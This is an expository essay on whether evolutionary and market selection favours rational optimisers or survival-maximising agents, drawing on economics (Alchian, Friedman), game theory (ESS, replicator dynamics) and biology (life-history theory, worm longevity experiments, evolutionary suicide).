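# Does evolutionary selection favour rational optimisers, and does it favour agents that maximise survival?

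## What does it mean to say that selection favours rational agents or survivors?

Selection is a change in the make-up of a population that happens because some types last longer, reproduce more or gain more resources than others. Biologists apply the idea to genes and organisms, and economists apply it to firms and investors. Authors in both fields have argued that competition removes agents that choose badly, so the agents that remain after long competition should behave like rational decision-makers, however they make their decisions. Authors often add a separate claim, that the remaining agents must be the best at surviving.

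Selection requires only a few conditions, and nobody involved has to understand the process. In *The roots of rationality*, Bhui, Dorst and colleagues name three ingredients of natural selection: individuals vary in their traits, offspring resemble their parents, and different traits go with different rates of survival and reproduction. Markets have rough equivalents. Firms differ in how they price, hire and invest, they tend to keep their habits, and those habits affect whether they grow or close.

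### The argument from competition among firms

Mid-century economics textbooks assumed that a firm picks the price and output that maximise its profit. Critics replied that managers do not know the demand and cost curves needed to calculate them. The economist Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, went further and argued that managers cannot follow the instruction "maximise profit" under uncertainty, because each action has a spread of possible outcomes and the spreads overlap. A manager can prefer a high average with a wide spread to a lower average with a narrow one, or the reverse, but neither spread is "the maximum".

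Alchian's solution was to look at the market instead of the manager. Firms survive if they make profits, however those profits came about, and disappear if they make losses. Suppose thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An observer who knows which road that is can still predict where the traffic will be after a while. Alchian applied the same reasoning to wages. Suppose wages rise and every businessman reports that he has not changed his workforce. Firms that happen to use less labour for each unit of capital now have lower costs than the others and survive more often. The industry's average ratio of labour to capital therefore falls, as an economist would predict, even though no firm adjusted to the higher wages.

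Alchian claimed much less about optimality. "Realized positive profits, not maximum profits, are the mark of success and viability," he wrote. A firm only has to do better than its actual competitors, just as the fastest runner wins a race even if all the runners loaf. He also thought luck played a large part, and illustrated this with a calculation from the mathematician Émile Borel. Two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day, and each pair stops when the winner of the first toss has lost the lead. After ten years about a hundred pairs are still playing, and if their heirs continue the game, a dozen or so are still playing after a thousand years. A firm's survival for a century is therefore weak evidence of good management unless one knows how many firms started out. Alchian accepted that firms act with a purpose, copying what has visibly worked for others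 and experimenting. But he doubted that this leads to an optimum, because in a changing environment a firm cannot tell how its other options would have turned out.

Milton Friedman drew a bolder conclusion in 1953. *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis* (Dutta and Radner, 1999) quotes him as arguing that, under a wide range of circumstances, firms behave as if they rationally sought to maximise their expected returns. In his account, businesses that happen to behave this way prosper and acquire the resources to expand, while those that don't lose resources and can stay open only with outside money. By referring to expected returns, Friedman answers, or at least sidesteps, Alchian's point about overlapping spreads. He ranks each spread by its probability-weighted average, so there is a maximum again.

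A firm can be better than its rivals without being the best possible. The economist Stephen Enke argued in 1951 that if competition is intense enough, only firms that have almost or completely optimised earn the profit they need to survive, as Blume and Easley (2007) recount in *Market Competition and Selection*. Blume and Easley add a condition that Alchian had already recognised, which is that selection works only on behaviour that is present, so competition cannot favour a profit maximiser if no firm maximises profit. The argument also needs something like heredity. A firm that sets its prices by tossing a coin and gets them right this year is no more likely to get them right next year, so its growth does not spread good pricing. Alchian's travellers satisfy this condition because they keep to their roads. Friedman's version, which is meant to hold even if chance determines what a firm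 does, needs an extra assumption to satisfy it. Even when such conditions hold, the conclusion is open to dispute, and Dutta and Radner built a model in which profit-maximising firms are certain to fail eventually.

### The parallel claim in biology

Biologists make a claim of the same form, that natural selection leads organisms to appear as if designed to maximise their fitness. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, describe this as a very useful approximation. Fitness here means a type's expected contribution to the future population through both survival and reproduction, so an unlucky individual of a fit type may contribute nothing.

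The claim is simplest where organisms do not affect their relatives. Levin and Grafen (2019) explain in *Inclusive fitness is an indispensable approximation for understanding organismal design* that the statistician and geneticist R. A. Fisher proved that natural selection always tends to raise average fitness in this case. Relatives complicate matters because they share genes, so a gene can spread by making its bearer help other bearers. W. D. Hamilton accounted for this with a quantity he named inclusive fitness, which is the number of offspring an individual would have without the help or harm of others, plus the effects of its own actions on everyone's offspring, each weighted by relatedness (one half for a full sibling, zero for an average stranger). Hamilton's rule follows from this definition. If a trait reduces its bearer's offspring by *c* and increases a relative's by *b*, it spreads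 if *rb* > *c*, where *r* is the relatedness between them. For example, a trait that makes an animal give up one offspring so that a full sibling can raise three more would spread, since half of three is more than one.

Levin and Grafen say that if a principle of this kind holds for individuals, organisms at equilibrium should look like rational actors who choose, from the forms and behaviours available to them, the one that maximises a certain quantity. Hamilton's quantity, inclusive fitness, plays this role only if selection is weak and the effects of social acts simply add up. If two animals that hunt together catch more than twice what one catches alone, it is unclear how much of the surplus belongs to each, and inclusive fitness becomes hard to define. Levin and Grafen grant this to the critics but defend inclusive fitness as an organising framework and an approximation. The dispute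 continues, with Wild and West replying to Lutz Fromhage and colleagues, who want to replace inclusive fitness with a different measure. Biologists can therefore agree that organisms look like maximisers and still disagree about which quantity they appear to maximise.

In both fields, the words "as if" limit the claim to behaviour. In Friedman's example, one can predict an expert billiard player's shots well by supposing that he solves the equations of motion for each ball, although he does not. If his shots were not close to the solution, he would not be an expert. One would test the hypothesis by checking whether a run of his shots departs from the formula, rather than by asking him about his methods. A player who calculates and a player with well-trained habits make the same shots on a familiar table, but they may make different shots on a sloping one. An "as if" claim that rests on past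 selection therefore holds for conditions like those in which the selection took place, and gives little information about behaviour outside them.

### Four things that selection might favour

"Selection favours rational agents" can mean that selection favours high fitness, a high probability of survival, consistent choice, or deliberate reasoning. Much of the disagreement comes from switching between these meanings.

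Economists usually take rationality to mean consistent choice, and expected utility is their standard account of it when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose Ann and Ben can each have £100 for certain or toss a coin that pays £250 or nothing, which is £125 on average. Ann's utility, the number that measures how much an outcome counts in her choices, is the square root of the money. The certain £100 is worth 10 to her and the toss is worth half of 15.8, or 7.9, so she takes the £100. Ben's utility is simply the amount of money, so he tosses the coin. Both maximise expected utility, the average of the utilities weighted by their probabilities, and neither is more rational than the other. The theory does rule out circular preferences, such as preferring tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea. A rational optimiser is an agent that has consistent preferences and chooses the option with the highest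 expected utility given its beliefs. It need not calculate anything because, as Bhui and colleagues note, if an agent's choices satisfy the axioms, one can represent them as maximising a stable ranking, whatever process produced them.

Bhui and colleagues distinguish the soundness of an agent's reasoning, the consistency of its choices and its biological fitness. Researchers on animal behaviour have their own labels for these three. Survival is different from all of them. An agent can do well on one of the four and badly on another, as the example of four imaginary mice shows.

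- The first mates frantically, leaves thirty young and dies within the season. It acts on reflex, and its preferences among foods run in a circle. It has high fitness and nothing else.
- The second is sterile, helps no relatives and sits in a deep burrow, where it outlives every other mouse in the field. Its food preferences are as circular as those of the first mouse, and it reasons no more.
- The third always eats the reddest berry in sight. No choice could be more consistent, or involve less thought, but the reddest berries are poisonous and it dies before it can breed.
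- The fourth deliberates at length over every meal, reverses its ranking each time it reconsiders, and is still deliberating when the owl arrives. It too leaves no young.

A real animal that lives longer usually has more chances to breed, and one with cyclic preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, may waste time and food. But these connections depend on particular circumstances, so each has to be shown to hold. A survival-maximiser is an agent that chooses whatever gives it the highest probability of continuing to exist. The definition of fitness doesn't imply that the fittest agent is a survival-maximiser, although the phrase "survival of the fittest" easily suggests it.

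### Payoffs and equilibrium

A further distinction is between material payoff and utility. Material payoff is the offspring, money or resources that determine success under selection, whatever the agent wants. Utility describes what the agent actually pursues. A shopkeeper who closes early every day to practise the cello may be a flawless rational optimiser even though closing early reduces their material payoff. The claim that selection favours rational optimisers therefore has two parts, either of which can be false on its own: that selection favours consistency, and that it favours agents whose consistent aim is material payoff.

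In many settings an agent's payoff also depends on what others do, so we cannot define its best choice without specifying their behaviour. Game theory is the mathematical study of such situations. Its main concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only its own strategy. A strategy may be mixed, meaning it picks among actions with fixed probabilities.

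For selection in a large population this is too weak, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) has a small example. Two players who both play A get 2 each, and every other combination pays 1 each. Everyone playing B is a Nash equilibrium, since a lone player who switches to A still gets 1. But once a few A-players are about, they sometimes meet each other and collect 2, and A takes over. The biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price defined a stricter concept, the evolutionarily stable strategy or ESS: a strategy that, once common, cannot be invaded by a rare alternative. Write π(x, y) for the payoff of strategy x against strategy y. A strategy s is an ESS if, for every alternative m, one of two conditions holds:

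- π(s, s) > π(m, s), so that m does worse against the common strategy; or
- π(s, s) = π(m, s) and π(s, m) > π(m, m), so that m does equally well against the common strategy but worse than s when the opponent plays m.

A strategy is an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) if, in a large population where individuals meet at random, sufficiently rare mutants always earn less on average than the incumbents. Every ESS is a Nash equilibrium, but some games, such as rock-paper-scissors, have no ESS. This overlap is a large part of why theorists hoped to derive rational behaviour from selection. Nash equilibrium began as a description of players who each respond as well as possible to the others, while an ESS requires only that strategies are inherited and that their payoffs count as fitness.

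Maynard Smith and Price's best-known example is the Hawk-Dove game, in which two animals meet over a resource of value *V*. A Hawk fights until it wins or suffers an injury, which lowers its payoff by *C*. A Dove retreats from a Hawk and shares with another Dove. If *C* is greater than *V*, the ESS is to play Hawk with probability *V*/*C*, which is 0.4 when *V* = 4 and *C* = 10. Against that strategy, Hawk and Dove both get 1.2 on average, so no individual can gain by changing. Each animal would get 2 in a population of only Doves, but selection would not keep the population that way, because a single Hawk in it would get 4.

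### Who or what survives

The Hawk-Dove example shows why a claim about survival must specify what survives. It could be the individual (a particular mouse or firm), the individual's type (a gene, strategy or business practice that many individuals carry and that can outlast them all), or the whole population. The first of the four mice dies young while its type flourishes. The Hawk that invades the Doves benefits its type but lowers the population's average payoff. Bhui and colleagues point out more generally that when agents respond to one another, the equilibrium they reach need not maximise any objective for the group, or even for its members.

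Selection, as defined at the outset, compares types. Its effects on individuals and populations are a separate question, and biologists have studied when the levels coincide. According to Levin and Grafen, treating the individual organism as the maximiser has succeeded because most genes within one body gain from the same outcomes, so its tissues and organs work to a common end. Groups seldom have that unity. *Neo-Darwinists and Neo-Aristotelians* discusses the work of Andy Gardner and Alan Grafen, who argue that a social group can come to act like a single purposive organism only where competition within it is negligible.

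We can now restate the two opening claims as questions. Does selection, given enough time, leave a population of agents that behave as rational optimisers? Does it leave agents that maximise their own chance of survival?

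## Does natural selection favour organisms that live as long as possible?

Many organisms don't live as long as their bodies could, so selection doesn't leave only agents that maximise their own chance of survival. A Pacific salmon swims upriver, spawns once and dies, and an annual plant dies after setting seed even in a mild winter. An extra year of life adds to fitness only through the offspring produced in that year and any help given to relatives. Whether selection favours a longer life therefore depends on how many offspring the extra time adds and how many the organism forgoes to live longer.

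### What immortality is worth

In 1954 the ecologist Lamont Cole calculated how much immortality would add to a plant's population growth. Suppose an immortal plant produces *B* offspring every year, all of which survive and breed a year later. Counting the parent, each plant becomes *B* + 1 plants after a year. The population of an annual that produces *B* + 1 offspring and then dies grows just as fast, if all its offspring also survive and breed. Immortality therefore adds as much to growth as one extra offspring a year, which for a plant with fifty offspring is a gain of 2%. This was puzzling because perennials are common, and they put a great deal of their resources into roots, bark and winter stores when, by this calculation, they could have made one more seed instead.

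Charnov and Schaffer (1973), in *Life history consequences of natural selection*, resolved the puzzle. Cole's comparison gives a seedling the same chance of getting through the year as an established plant, namely certainty. Let *p* be the chance that an adult survives to the next breeding season, and *c* the chance that a seed does. An annual with *A* seeds then multiplies by *cA* each year, and a perennial with *B* seeds multiplies by *cB* + *p*. The two grow equally fast when

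*cA* = *cB* + *p*, or *A* = *B* + *p*/*c*.

So the adult's survival is worth *p*/*c* seeds, which is 90 when *p* = 0.9 and *c* = 0.01. At these values, a perennial that makes ten seeds a year just maintains its numbers (0.01 × 10 + 0.9 = 1), while an annual needs a hundred seeds to do the same. Cole's answer is the special case in which *p* and *c* both equal 1. An immortal parent is still worth one offspring that lives to breed, but at *c* = 0.01 a plant must make a hundred seeds to get one.

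Selection therefore favours long life where adults are safe and most of the young die. If grazing cuts *p* to 0.3, the adult's survival is worth 30 seeds instead of 90. If the plant also grows on bare ground where one seed in ten succeeds, its survival is worth only three seeds, and a plant that can turn its winter stores into four extra seeds does better to breed once and die. It also matters how much of the effort of breeding is fixed. A salmon has to swim upriver whether it lays many eggs or few, so holding back some eggs for another year saves it little effort, and it does better to breed in a single burst. These comparisons use average survival rates, which are misleading if bad years kill every seedling at once. A later section covers this problem of shared risk.

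The formula also applies to an organism that never dies and never reproduces. Its growth factor is exactly 1, so its numbers stay constant, and any type with a growth factor above 1 eventually outnumbers it. It would come to dominate only if every other type were shrinking.

### Why bodies wear out

Cole's comparison and its correction both treat *p* as constant through adult life, but in most animals it falls with age. Austad and Hoffman (2018), in *Is antagonistic pleiotropy ubiquitous in aging biology?*, cite dozens of field studies that found ageing in wild animals, so it is not confined to zoos and homes, where animals outlive their natural span. The biologist George Williams thought it remarkable that a body able to build itself from a single cell should fail at the apparently simpler task of maintaining itself.

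The explanation starts from Peter Medawar's idea that selection weakens with age. Suppose an animal does not age, has an 80% chance of surviving accidents and predators each year, and breeds equally well every year from age one. On average it gets four breeding seasons. A mutation that kills every carrier just before its twentieth birthday would remove only 1.4% of expected lifetime offspring, because few animals would have lived that long anyway. Harmful mutations with such late effects can build up over the generations because selection barely opposes them. In 1966 W. D. Hamilton generalised this by calculating how a change in mortality or fecundity at each age alters a population's growth rate. Extra mortality matters less at ages when an animal can expect fewer further offspring, and it does not matter at all after the last offspring if the parent gives no further help.

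In 1957 Williams added that selection can actively promote a gene that harms its bearer late in life. Suppose the same lethal mutation also raises the number of young in the first season by 10%. The first season supplies a fifth of lifetime offspring, so the mutation adds 2% to the lifetime total, while its lethal effect removes 1.4%. In a population of stable size the gene spreads, and the animals now die by twenty. Biologists call this antagonistic pleiotropy (pleiotropy is the effect of one gene on several traits). Thomas Kirkwood's disposable soma theory applies similar reasoning to resources. Food that an animal uses to repair its body (the soma) is not available for breeding, so selection does not favour keeping the body in better repair than its likely lifespan requires.

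On these theories, a population in which more animals die by accident should evolve to age faster. Stearns, Ackermann and colleagues (2000) tested this in *Experimental evolution of aging, growth, and reproduction in fruitflies* by imposing different rates of random death on populations of flies. Austad and Hoffman say the experiment ran for 60 generations. Flies in the high-mortality populations evolved shorter lives and reached peak fecundity earlier. Austad and Hoffman report a similar contrast between mainland opossums and opossums on an island without predators.

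But long-lived organisms do not always have fewer young. *Inverse correlation between longevity and developmental rate among wild C. elegans strains* cites wild guppies in which the long-lived fish also grow faster and produce more offspring. Comparing individuals or populations can hide a trade-off, since a fish with more food may both live longer and produce more offspring. An experimenter can test for a trade-off more directly by changing one gene and letting organisms with the two versions compete.

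### Long-lived worms in competition

The nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long, is useful for testing this question because single mutations can greatly lengthen its life. In *Evolution of lifespan in C. elegans*, Walker, McColl and colleagues (2000) studied worms with a mutation in the gene *age-1*, which live about 65% longer than normal worms. When mutant and normal worms shared a dish with plenty of food, neither outcompeted the other. When food came only at intervals, as it probably does in nature, the long-lived worms quickly died out, according to Austad and Hoffman.

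Savory, Benton and colleagues (2014), in *Stressful environments can indirectly select for increased longevity*, repeated the competition with added heat. They started each population with two normal worms and two *age-1* mutants and followed it for 24 days, or at most nine generations. Half the populations always had food, and half ran short before each move to a fresh supply. Within each half, some populations stayed at a comfortable 20°C, and others spent three separate days at either 27°C or 30°C. There were eight populations for each combination of food and temperature. The researchers measured the proportions of the two types by hatching about fifty eggs from each population at 27°C, where *age-1* larvae stop developing and normal larvae grow up.

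The results at 20°C matched those of Walker and colleagues. The proportion of long-lived mutants hardly changed when food was plentiful and fell when it was short. But with plentiful food and bouts of 30°C, the mutants increased rapidly because they withstand heat better. Savory and colleagues therefore describe the selection for longevity as indirect. When food was short, the same bouts of heat made no significant difference to the mutants' decline.

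Mutations that weaken the gene *daf-2*, which codes for a receptor resembling the human insulin receptor, have a larger effect and can double a worm's lifespan. The worms look healthy, but *Fitness cost of extended lifespan in Caenorhabditis elegans* (Jenkins, McColl and Lithgow, 2004) found that their fitness was dramatically reduced under laboratory selection. Austad and Hoffman report that in direct competition with normal worms, the mutants were extinct within four generations on constant food and within three when food came in pulses.

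The size of the handicap is surprising at first, since the mutants are far from sterile. In *A Demographic Analysis of the Fitness Cost of Extended Longevity*, Chen, Senturk and colleagues (2007) followed the survival and reproduction of 1,000 normal worms and 800 long-lived *daf-2* and *clk-1* mutants. The *daf-2* worms lived 111% longer on average than normal worms, and their net reproductive rate, roughly the number of offspring a newborn can expect to have, was only 18% lower. The *clk-1* worms lived 27% longer, and their net reproductive rate was 44% lower.

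But offspring totals leave out timing, and the *daf-2* worms have fewer offspring early in life. In a growing population, early offspring count for more because they start breeding sooner. Suppose one worm and its descendants each leave a hundred young at three days old, while another worm and its descendants do so at four. After twelve days, the faster line has completed four generations and numbers a hundred million, while the slower has completed three and numbers one million. Living twice as long would not help the slower line, because a hermaphrodite worm's extra days come mostly after it has stopped laying eggs.

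A mutation that lengthens life in the laboratory may not do so in the wild. Austad and Hoffman mention that a long-lived *daf-2* mutant loses its survival advantage when it lives in soil rather than on laboratory agar.

These contests show that particular long-lived mutants lose to normal worms, and under which conditions, but not that a longer life must always mean fewer offspring. In budding yeast, 65% of the strains that live longer because of a single deleted gene do worse than normal yeast in direct competition, but the rest do not. Duxbury, Carlsson and colleagues describe worms in which lowering the activity of the *daf-2* pathway only in adulthood lengthens life without reducing fecundity. Lind, Carlsson and colleagues (2021), in *Cost-free lifespan extension via optimization of gene expression in adulthood*, interpret a result of this kind through the developmental theory of ageing,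 which holds that selection tunes gene activity for growth and early breeding and is too weak later in life to readjust it. On this account, a longer life may be possible without any loss of offspring, even though evolution has not produced it. Williams and Kirkwood explain worms' early deaths by the reproduction that a longer life would sacrifice, whereas the developmental theory explains them by very weak selection after breeding. Neither account gives any reason to expect maximal lifespans.

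Selection may even favour an earlier death when the survivors are close kin. Colonies of *C. elegans* consist largely of clones living on small patches of food, and an old worm that no longer breeds eats food its descendants could use. Galimov and Gems (2020), in *Shorter life and reduced fecundity can increase colony fitness*, simulated such colonies and found that shorter lifespans increased colony fitness under some conditions. Under classical theory, this kind of programmed death should not evolve in most species, because their neighbours are not clones.

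### When persistence is all there is

Where nothing reproduces, selection can act only on differences in survival. *From survivors to replicators* (Bourrat, 2013) quotes the biologist Leigh Van Valen's example of a beach. Granite consists mostly of feldspar and quartz. Weathering turns the feldspar to clay but does little to the quartz, so rivers and waves leave beaches made largely of quartz grains. This fits the definition of selection, even though the grains don't reproduce.

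Bourrat built computer models to see where such selection leads. He began with 5,000 "survivors", entities that cannot reproduce. Each has a fixed chance of surviving each time step, drawn at random between 0 and 0.99. The fragile ones disappear first. An entity with a survival rate of 0.99 has a 37% chance of lasting a hundred steps, while one with a rate of 0.9 has a chance of about 1 in 40,000. The remaining population therefore becomes more durable as it shrinks, and eventually it dies out.

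Next he replaced one survivor with a mutant that produces offspring at the model's highest rate, ten per step, but cannot pass on the ability to reproduce. In a typical run the mutant died before step 300, and the whole population had died out by about step 700. He then let the mutant pass the ability on to at most 20% of its offspring. The population shrank for about 15 steps, then recovered to full size by around step 100, with roughly one in ten members able to reproduce.

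Even then, the most durable entities did not take over. Those with a survival rate of 0.99 levelled off at about 5% of the population because offspring drew their survival rates at random instead of inheriting them. Once Bourrat made survival rates heritable, the most durable type spread through the population. In another model, he let how reliably parents passed on the ability to reproduce vary through small mutations, up or down with equal probability. After about 104,000 steps, more than 99.5% of the population could reproduce. Mutations that improved transmission spread because they produced more reproducers to carry them, while mutations that weakened it died out with their bearers.

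Bourrat's models are limited because he inserted the crucial mutant by hand, with the best values the program allowed, and did not say how likely such a mutant would be in chemistry. Within the models, though, durability on its own only delays extinction. The philosopher Samir Okasha regards selection among things that do not reproduce as weak and uninteresting because it cannot lead to adaptations, and Peter Godfrey-Smith calls it a very artificial extension of Darwin's theory. Bourrat replies that it could produce complex adaptations in principle, given extraordinary luck or an enormous population. Without reproduction, a lucky change cannot multiply and give the next one many places to occur.

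The molecular biologist W. Ford Doolittle has used persistence to defend a version of the Gaia hypothesis, the idea that life and its surroundings form a system whose behaviour, such as regulating temperature, generally benefits life. Critics, once including Doolittle, had objected that natural selection needs competing, reproducing individuals, and there is only one biosphere. He later argued that a thing that changes as it persists can acquire features that help it persist. If life began on many planets, the biospheres that lasted billions of years should, on average, have more stabilising features than those that died out early, even though no biosphere reproduced.

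Arthur and Wilkinson (2026), in *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, are sympathetic to Gaia but doubt that this version explains much. They argue that selection by survival, in its plainest form, is close to a tautology, since whatever survives has properties that enabled it to survive. Applied to the Earth, it means only that if the biosphere had failed, nobody would be here to discuss it. They accept that the idea explains more when the things that persist change over time. For a single planet, however, they think a better fit may be "sequential selection", in which one system passes through unstable states until it reaches one that lasts. They would rather test such ideas in simulations than argue over whether to call them Darwinian. In *A Pricean formalization of Gaia*, Bourrat defends the Darwinian label, provided that processes at a lower level, such as the level of ecosystems, can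 supply the adaptations.

Long persistence is also weak evidence of good design, since luck can explain it, as Alchian noted of old firms. Even where selection by persistence works as Doolittle describes, the things that persist need not choose or pursue survival, as with a quartz grain, which lasts because it is hard.

### Types that destroy their own population

Reproduction rescued Bourrat's population, but the spread of a type that reproduces well can also drive a population to extinction, which theorists call evolutionary suicide. Suppose, for example, that bacteria survive famines using a substance that "producers" make and all the bacteria use, and let *x* be the share of cheaters that make none. Each producer leaves 3(1 − *x*) descendants per famine. Each cheater saves the resources needed to make the substance and leaves 1.5 times as many descendants, 4.5(1 − *x*).

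| Share of cheaters | Descendants per producer | Descendants per cheater | Growth factor of the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.70 | 4.05 | 2.84 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 2.25 | 1.88 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 95% | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.22 |

Cheaters do better than producers in every row, so their share always rises. Starting from one in a thousand, they pass three quarters of the population after about twenty famines, and the population then shrinks. Selection does not reverse the decline, because a producer still leaves fewer descendants than the cheater beside it. If a population of cheaters alone could replace its numbers, their spread would leave the population worse off but alive, as when Hawks invade a population of Doves.

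The soil bacterium *Myxococcus xanthus* faces a real version of this problem. When food runs out, tens of thousands of cells gather into a mound called a fruiting body. A small minority turn into hardy spores, and the others die or stay as ordinary cells. Some mutants, called cheaters, make few spores on their own but more than their share when mixed with normal cells. In *Competitive fates of bacterial social parasites*, Fiegna and Velicer (2003) put several cheaters through repeated cycles of starvation, spore formation and germination alongside the normal strain. Some cheaters persisted, and others drove themselves extinct. *Ecological histories govern social exploitation by microorganisms* (2024) reviews the laboratory work since then and reports that cheaters can spread rapidly by exploiting cooperators, and that in some cases the whole population has crashed or died out.

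These experiments mix strains in flasks, where the cheaters are surrounded by the strain they exploit. Natural populations of the bacterium are more varied. A laboratory cheater typically exploits the strain from which it descends, and *Allopatric divergence of cooperators confers cheating resistance* reports that cooperators that evolved apart from that strain can resist the cheater. A cheater may therefore destroy the population it arose in but fail to spread further, leaving cooperators from elsewhere to replace it.

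## Does evolution in games remove irrational play?

In game theory, avoiding strictly dominated strategies is a very weak requirement for rationality. A strategy is strictly dominated if some other strategy, pure or mixed, gives a higher payoff whatever the other players do, so no belief about them could justify playing it. Selection removes such strategies in the standard model of evolution in games, but some survive indefinitely in other models that differ only in how successful strategies spread.

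### Why a dominated strategy dies out

Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker introduced the standard model, the replicator dynamics, in 1978. Individuals in a very large population meet at random, play the strategy they inherited, and have offspring in proportion to their payoffs. (In a small population an individual can also gain by harming its rivals, which a later section covers.) Let *x*ᵢ be the share of the population that plays strategy *i*, *F*ᵢ that strategy's average payoff in the current population, and *F̄* the average payoff of everyone. Then

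d*x*ᵢ/d*t* = *x*ᵢ(*F*ᵢ − *F̄*).

A strategy with a 10% share and a payoff 0.5 above average is therefore gaining 5 percentage points per unit of time.

Dividing both sides by *x*ᵢ gives the strategy's growth rate per head, which is also the rate of change of the logarithm of its share. If we subtract the equation for strategy *i* from the one for strategy *j*, the population average cancels:

d/d*t* ln(*x*ⱼ/*x*ᵢ) = *F*ⱼ − *F*ᵢ.

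Suppose strategy *i* strictly dominates strategy *j*. The right-hand side is then at most −ε in every possible population, for some fixed ε > 0. The ratio of *j*-players to *i*-players therefore shrinks at least as fast as *e*^(−ε*t*). Since the share of *i*-players cannot exceed 1, the share of *j*-players goes to zero. Ethan Akin proved this in 1980 for any starting population that contains every strategy.

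The argument also works when D is dominated only by a mixture of strategies, as Viossat (2011) shows in *Deterministic monotone dynamics and dominated strategies*, a survey of such results. Suppose that tossing a coin between A and B always does better than D. Then ½ ln *x*_A + ½ ln *x*_B − ln *x*_D rises at a rate of at least ε. Shares are at most 1, so the first two terms never exceed zero, and ln *x*_D must fall without limit. D dies out even though no individual tosses a coin. Once D is nearly gone, strategies that were good only against D may become dominated, and they disappear in turn.

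### Average fitness can fall while selection runs

In a Prisoner's Dilemma, each of two players can cooperate, which lowers their own payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3, or defect, which changes neither. Two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 0. If a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets −1 and the defector gets 3. (These payoffs are added to a baseline number of offspring, so a negative payoff means fewer offspring than usual.) Defecting strictly dominates cooperating because it gives a player 1 more whatever the other player does.

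If a share *x* of the population cooperates, a cooperator gets 3*x* − 1 on average, a defector gets 3*x*, and the population average is 2*x*. The replicator equation becomes d*x*/d*t* = −*x*(1 − *x*). If 99% cooperate at the start, the share falls to 50% after 4.6 units of time and to 1% after 9.2. Selection removes cooperation, the irrational strategy, and the population loses nearly all the gains from it, as the average payoff falls from 1.98 to 1 and then to 0.02.

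This seems to contradict Fisher's best-known result. His fundamental theorem of natural selection (1930) equates the rate of increase in mean fitness with the additive genetic variance in fitness, roughly the part of the variation in fitness that comes from the separate effects of genes. A variance cannot be negative, so mean fitness apparently cannot fall. In 1972 George Price removed the contradiction by proposing that the theorem covers only part of the change in mean fitness, the part that would occur if gene frequencies shifted while each gene's average effect on fitness stayed the same.

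The Prisoner's Dilemma illustrates this if we treat the two types as clones, so that each type's payoff corresponds to a gene's average effect. When half the population cooperates, cooperators get 0.5 and defectors get 1.5, so the variance in payoffs is 0.25. The share of cooperators is falling at a rate of 0.25. If both payoffs stayed fixed, replacing cooperators with defectors, who get 1 more, would raise the average at a rate of 0.25, which equals the variance, in line with Fisher's theorem. But everyone now meets fewer cooperators, which lowers both payoffs at a rate of 0.75, so the average falls at a rate of 0.5.

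The philosopher Birch (2015) argues in *Natural selection and the maximization of fitness* that selection often causes the rest of the change as well as the positive part, so it is wrong to credit selection with only the positive part and treat the rest as a change in the environment. Okasha has suggested reading the theorem as a claim about selection in a constant environment, where "environment" includes the make-up of the population. Birch replies that this makes the claim empty in cases like this one. Selection works by changing the make-up of the population, so it cannot act while that stays constant. The example supports Birch, since only the spread of defectors lowers anyone's payoff.

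Biologists who say that selection maximises fitness may mean any of four things. Birch separates these by whose fitness is meant (the population's average or each individual's) and by whether the claim concerns the end point or the direction of change. The Prisoner's Dilemma and the sickle-cell gene give opposite answers about whose fitness is maximised. One copy of the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria, while two copies cause a severe disease. Suppose that, where malaria is common, a child's chance of surviving is 0.9 with no copies, 1 with one copy and 0.2 with two. In the simplest genetic model, selection raises average fitness until one in nine copies of the gene is the sickle version. At that point only about a fifth of newborns have exactly one sickle copy, the best combination, because parents who have it cannot pass it on reliably.

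| Claim | Prisoner's Dilemma | Sickle-cell gene |
|---|---|---|
| Average fitness is at its maximum at a stable equilibrium | False | True |
| Selection pushes average fitness upwards | False | True |
| At a stable equilibrium, each individual does the best it can, given what others do | True | False |
| Selection pushes the population towards such a state | True | False |

The claims about individuals are closer to what economists mean by rational behaviour, and a defender can try to defend them against the sickle-cell case. Peter Hammerstein compares evolution to a streetcar that makes temporary stops, determined by genetic detail, before its final stop at a Nash equilibrium. For example, a mutation that put both versions of the gene on one chromosome would let parents pass on the protection reliably. Birch accepts this argument only with the added factual assumption that the environment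 stays the same for long enough and suitable mutations arise.

Average fitness can also fall when no individual's fitness depends on what others do, as the statistician Patrick Moran showed in 1964 with a model of two interacting genes. Selection favours good combinations of genes regardless of whether sexual reproduction will break them up. Birch concludes that biologists should stop looking for a universal principle of maximisation and instead show, for each trait, that the conditions for a more limited principle held.

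### What has to grow in proportion to payoff

Selection removes dominated strategies in many models besides the replicator dynamics. *Evolutionary stability in asymmetric games* (Samuelson and Zhang, 1992) defines two broad classes of model. In a monotonic dynamic, a strategy with a higher payoff always has a higher growth rate per head. This removes any pure strategy that another pure strategy dominates, because the dominated strategy's share still falls steadily relative to the other's. In an aggregate monotonic dynamic, a mixture with a higher payoff also has a higher growth rate, where a mixture's growth rate is the weighted average of the growth rates of its parts. This also removes strategies that only a mixture dominates.

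Mixtures need the stronger condition because offspring may not increase in proportion to payoff. Suppose the payoff is food and a strategy's growth rate is the square root of its food, so each extra unit adds less than the one before. Rivals spend half their time on each of two behaviours. Strategy A gets 100 units of food against one behaviour and none against the other, B gets the reverse, and C always gets 36. Tossing a coin between A and B yields 50 units on average whatever the rivals do, so the mixture strictly dominates C. But A and B each grow at an average rate of 5, halfway between 10 and 0, while C grows at 6 and takes over despite being dominated in food. Hofbauer and Weibull (1996) proved in *Evolutionary Selection against Dominated Strategies* that a property they call convex monotonicity is sufficient, and essentially necessary, for the removal of all strictly dominated pure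 strategies. In the food example, this property would hold if each extra unit of food added at least as much to growth as the one before.

### Separate generations

The replicator equation treats births and deaths as a continuous flow. Many insects and annual plants reproduce in separate generations, and the natural version of the equation for them multiplies each strategy's share every generation by its payoff divided by the average payoff. Growth over many generations is then a product instead of a sum, which reduces the long-run growth of strategies whose payoffs fluctuate.

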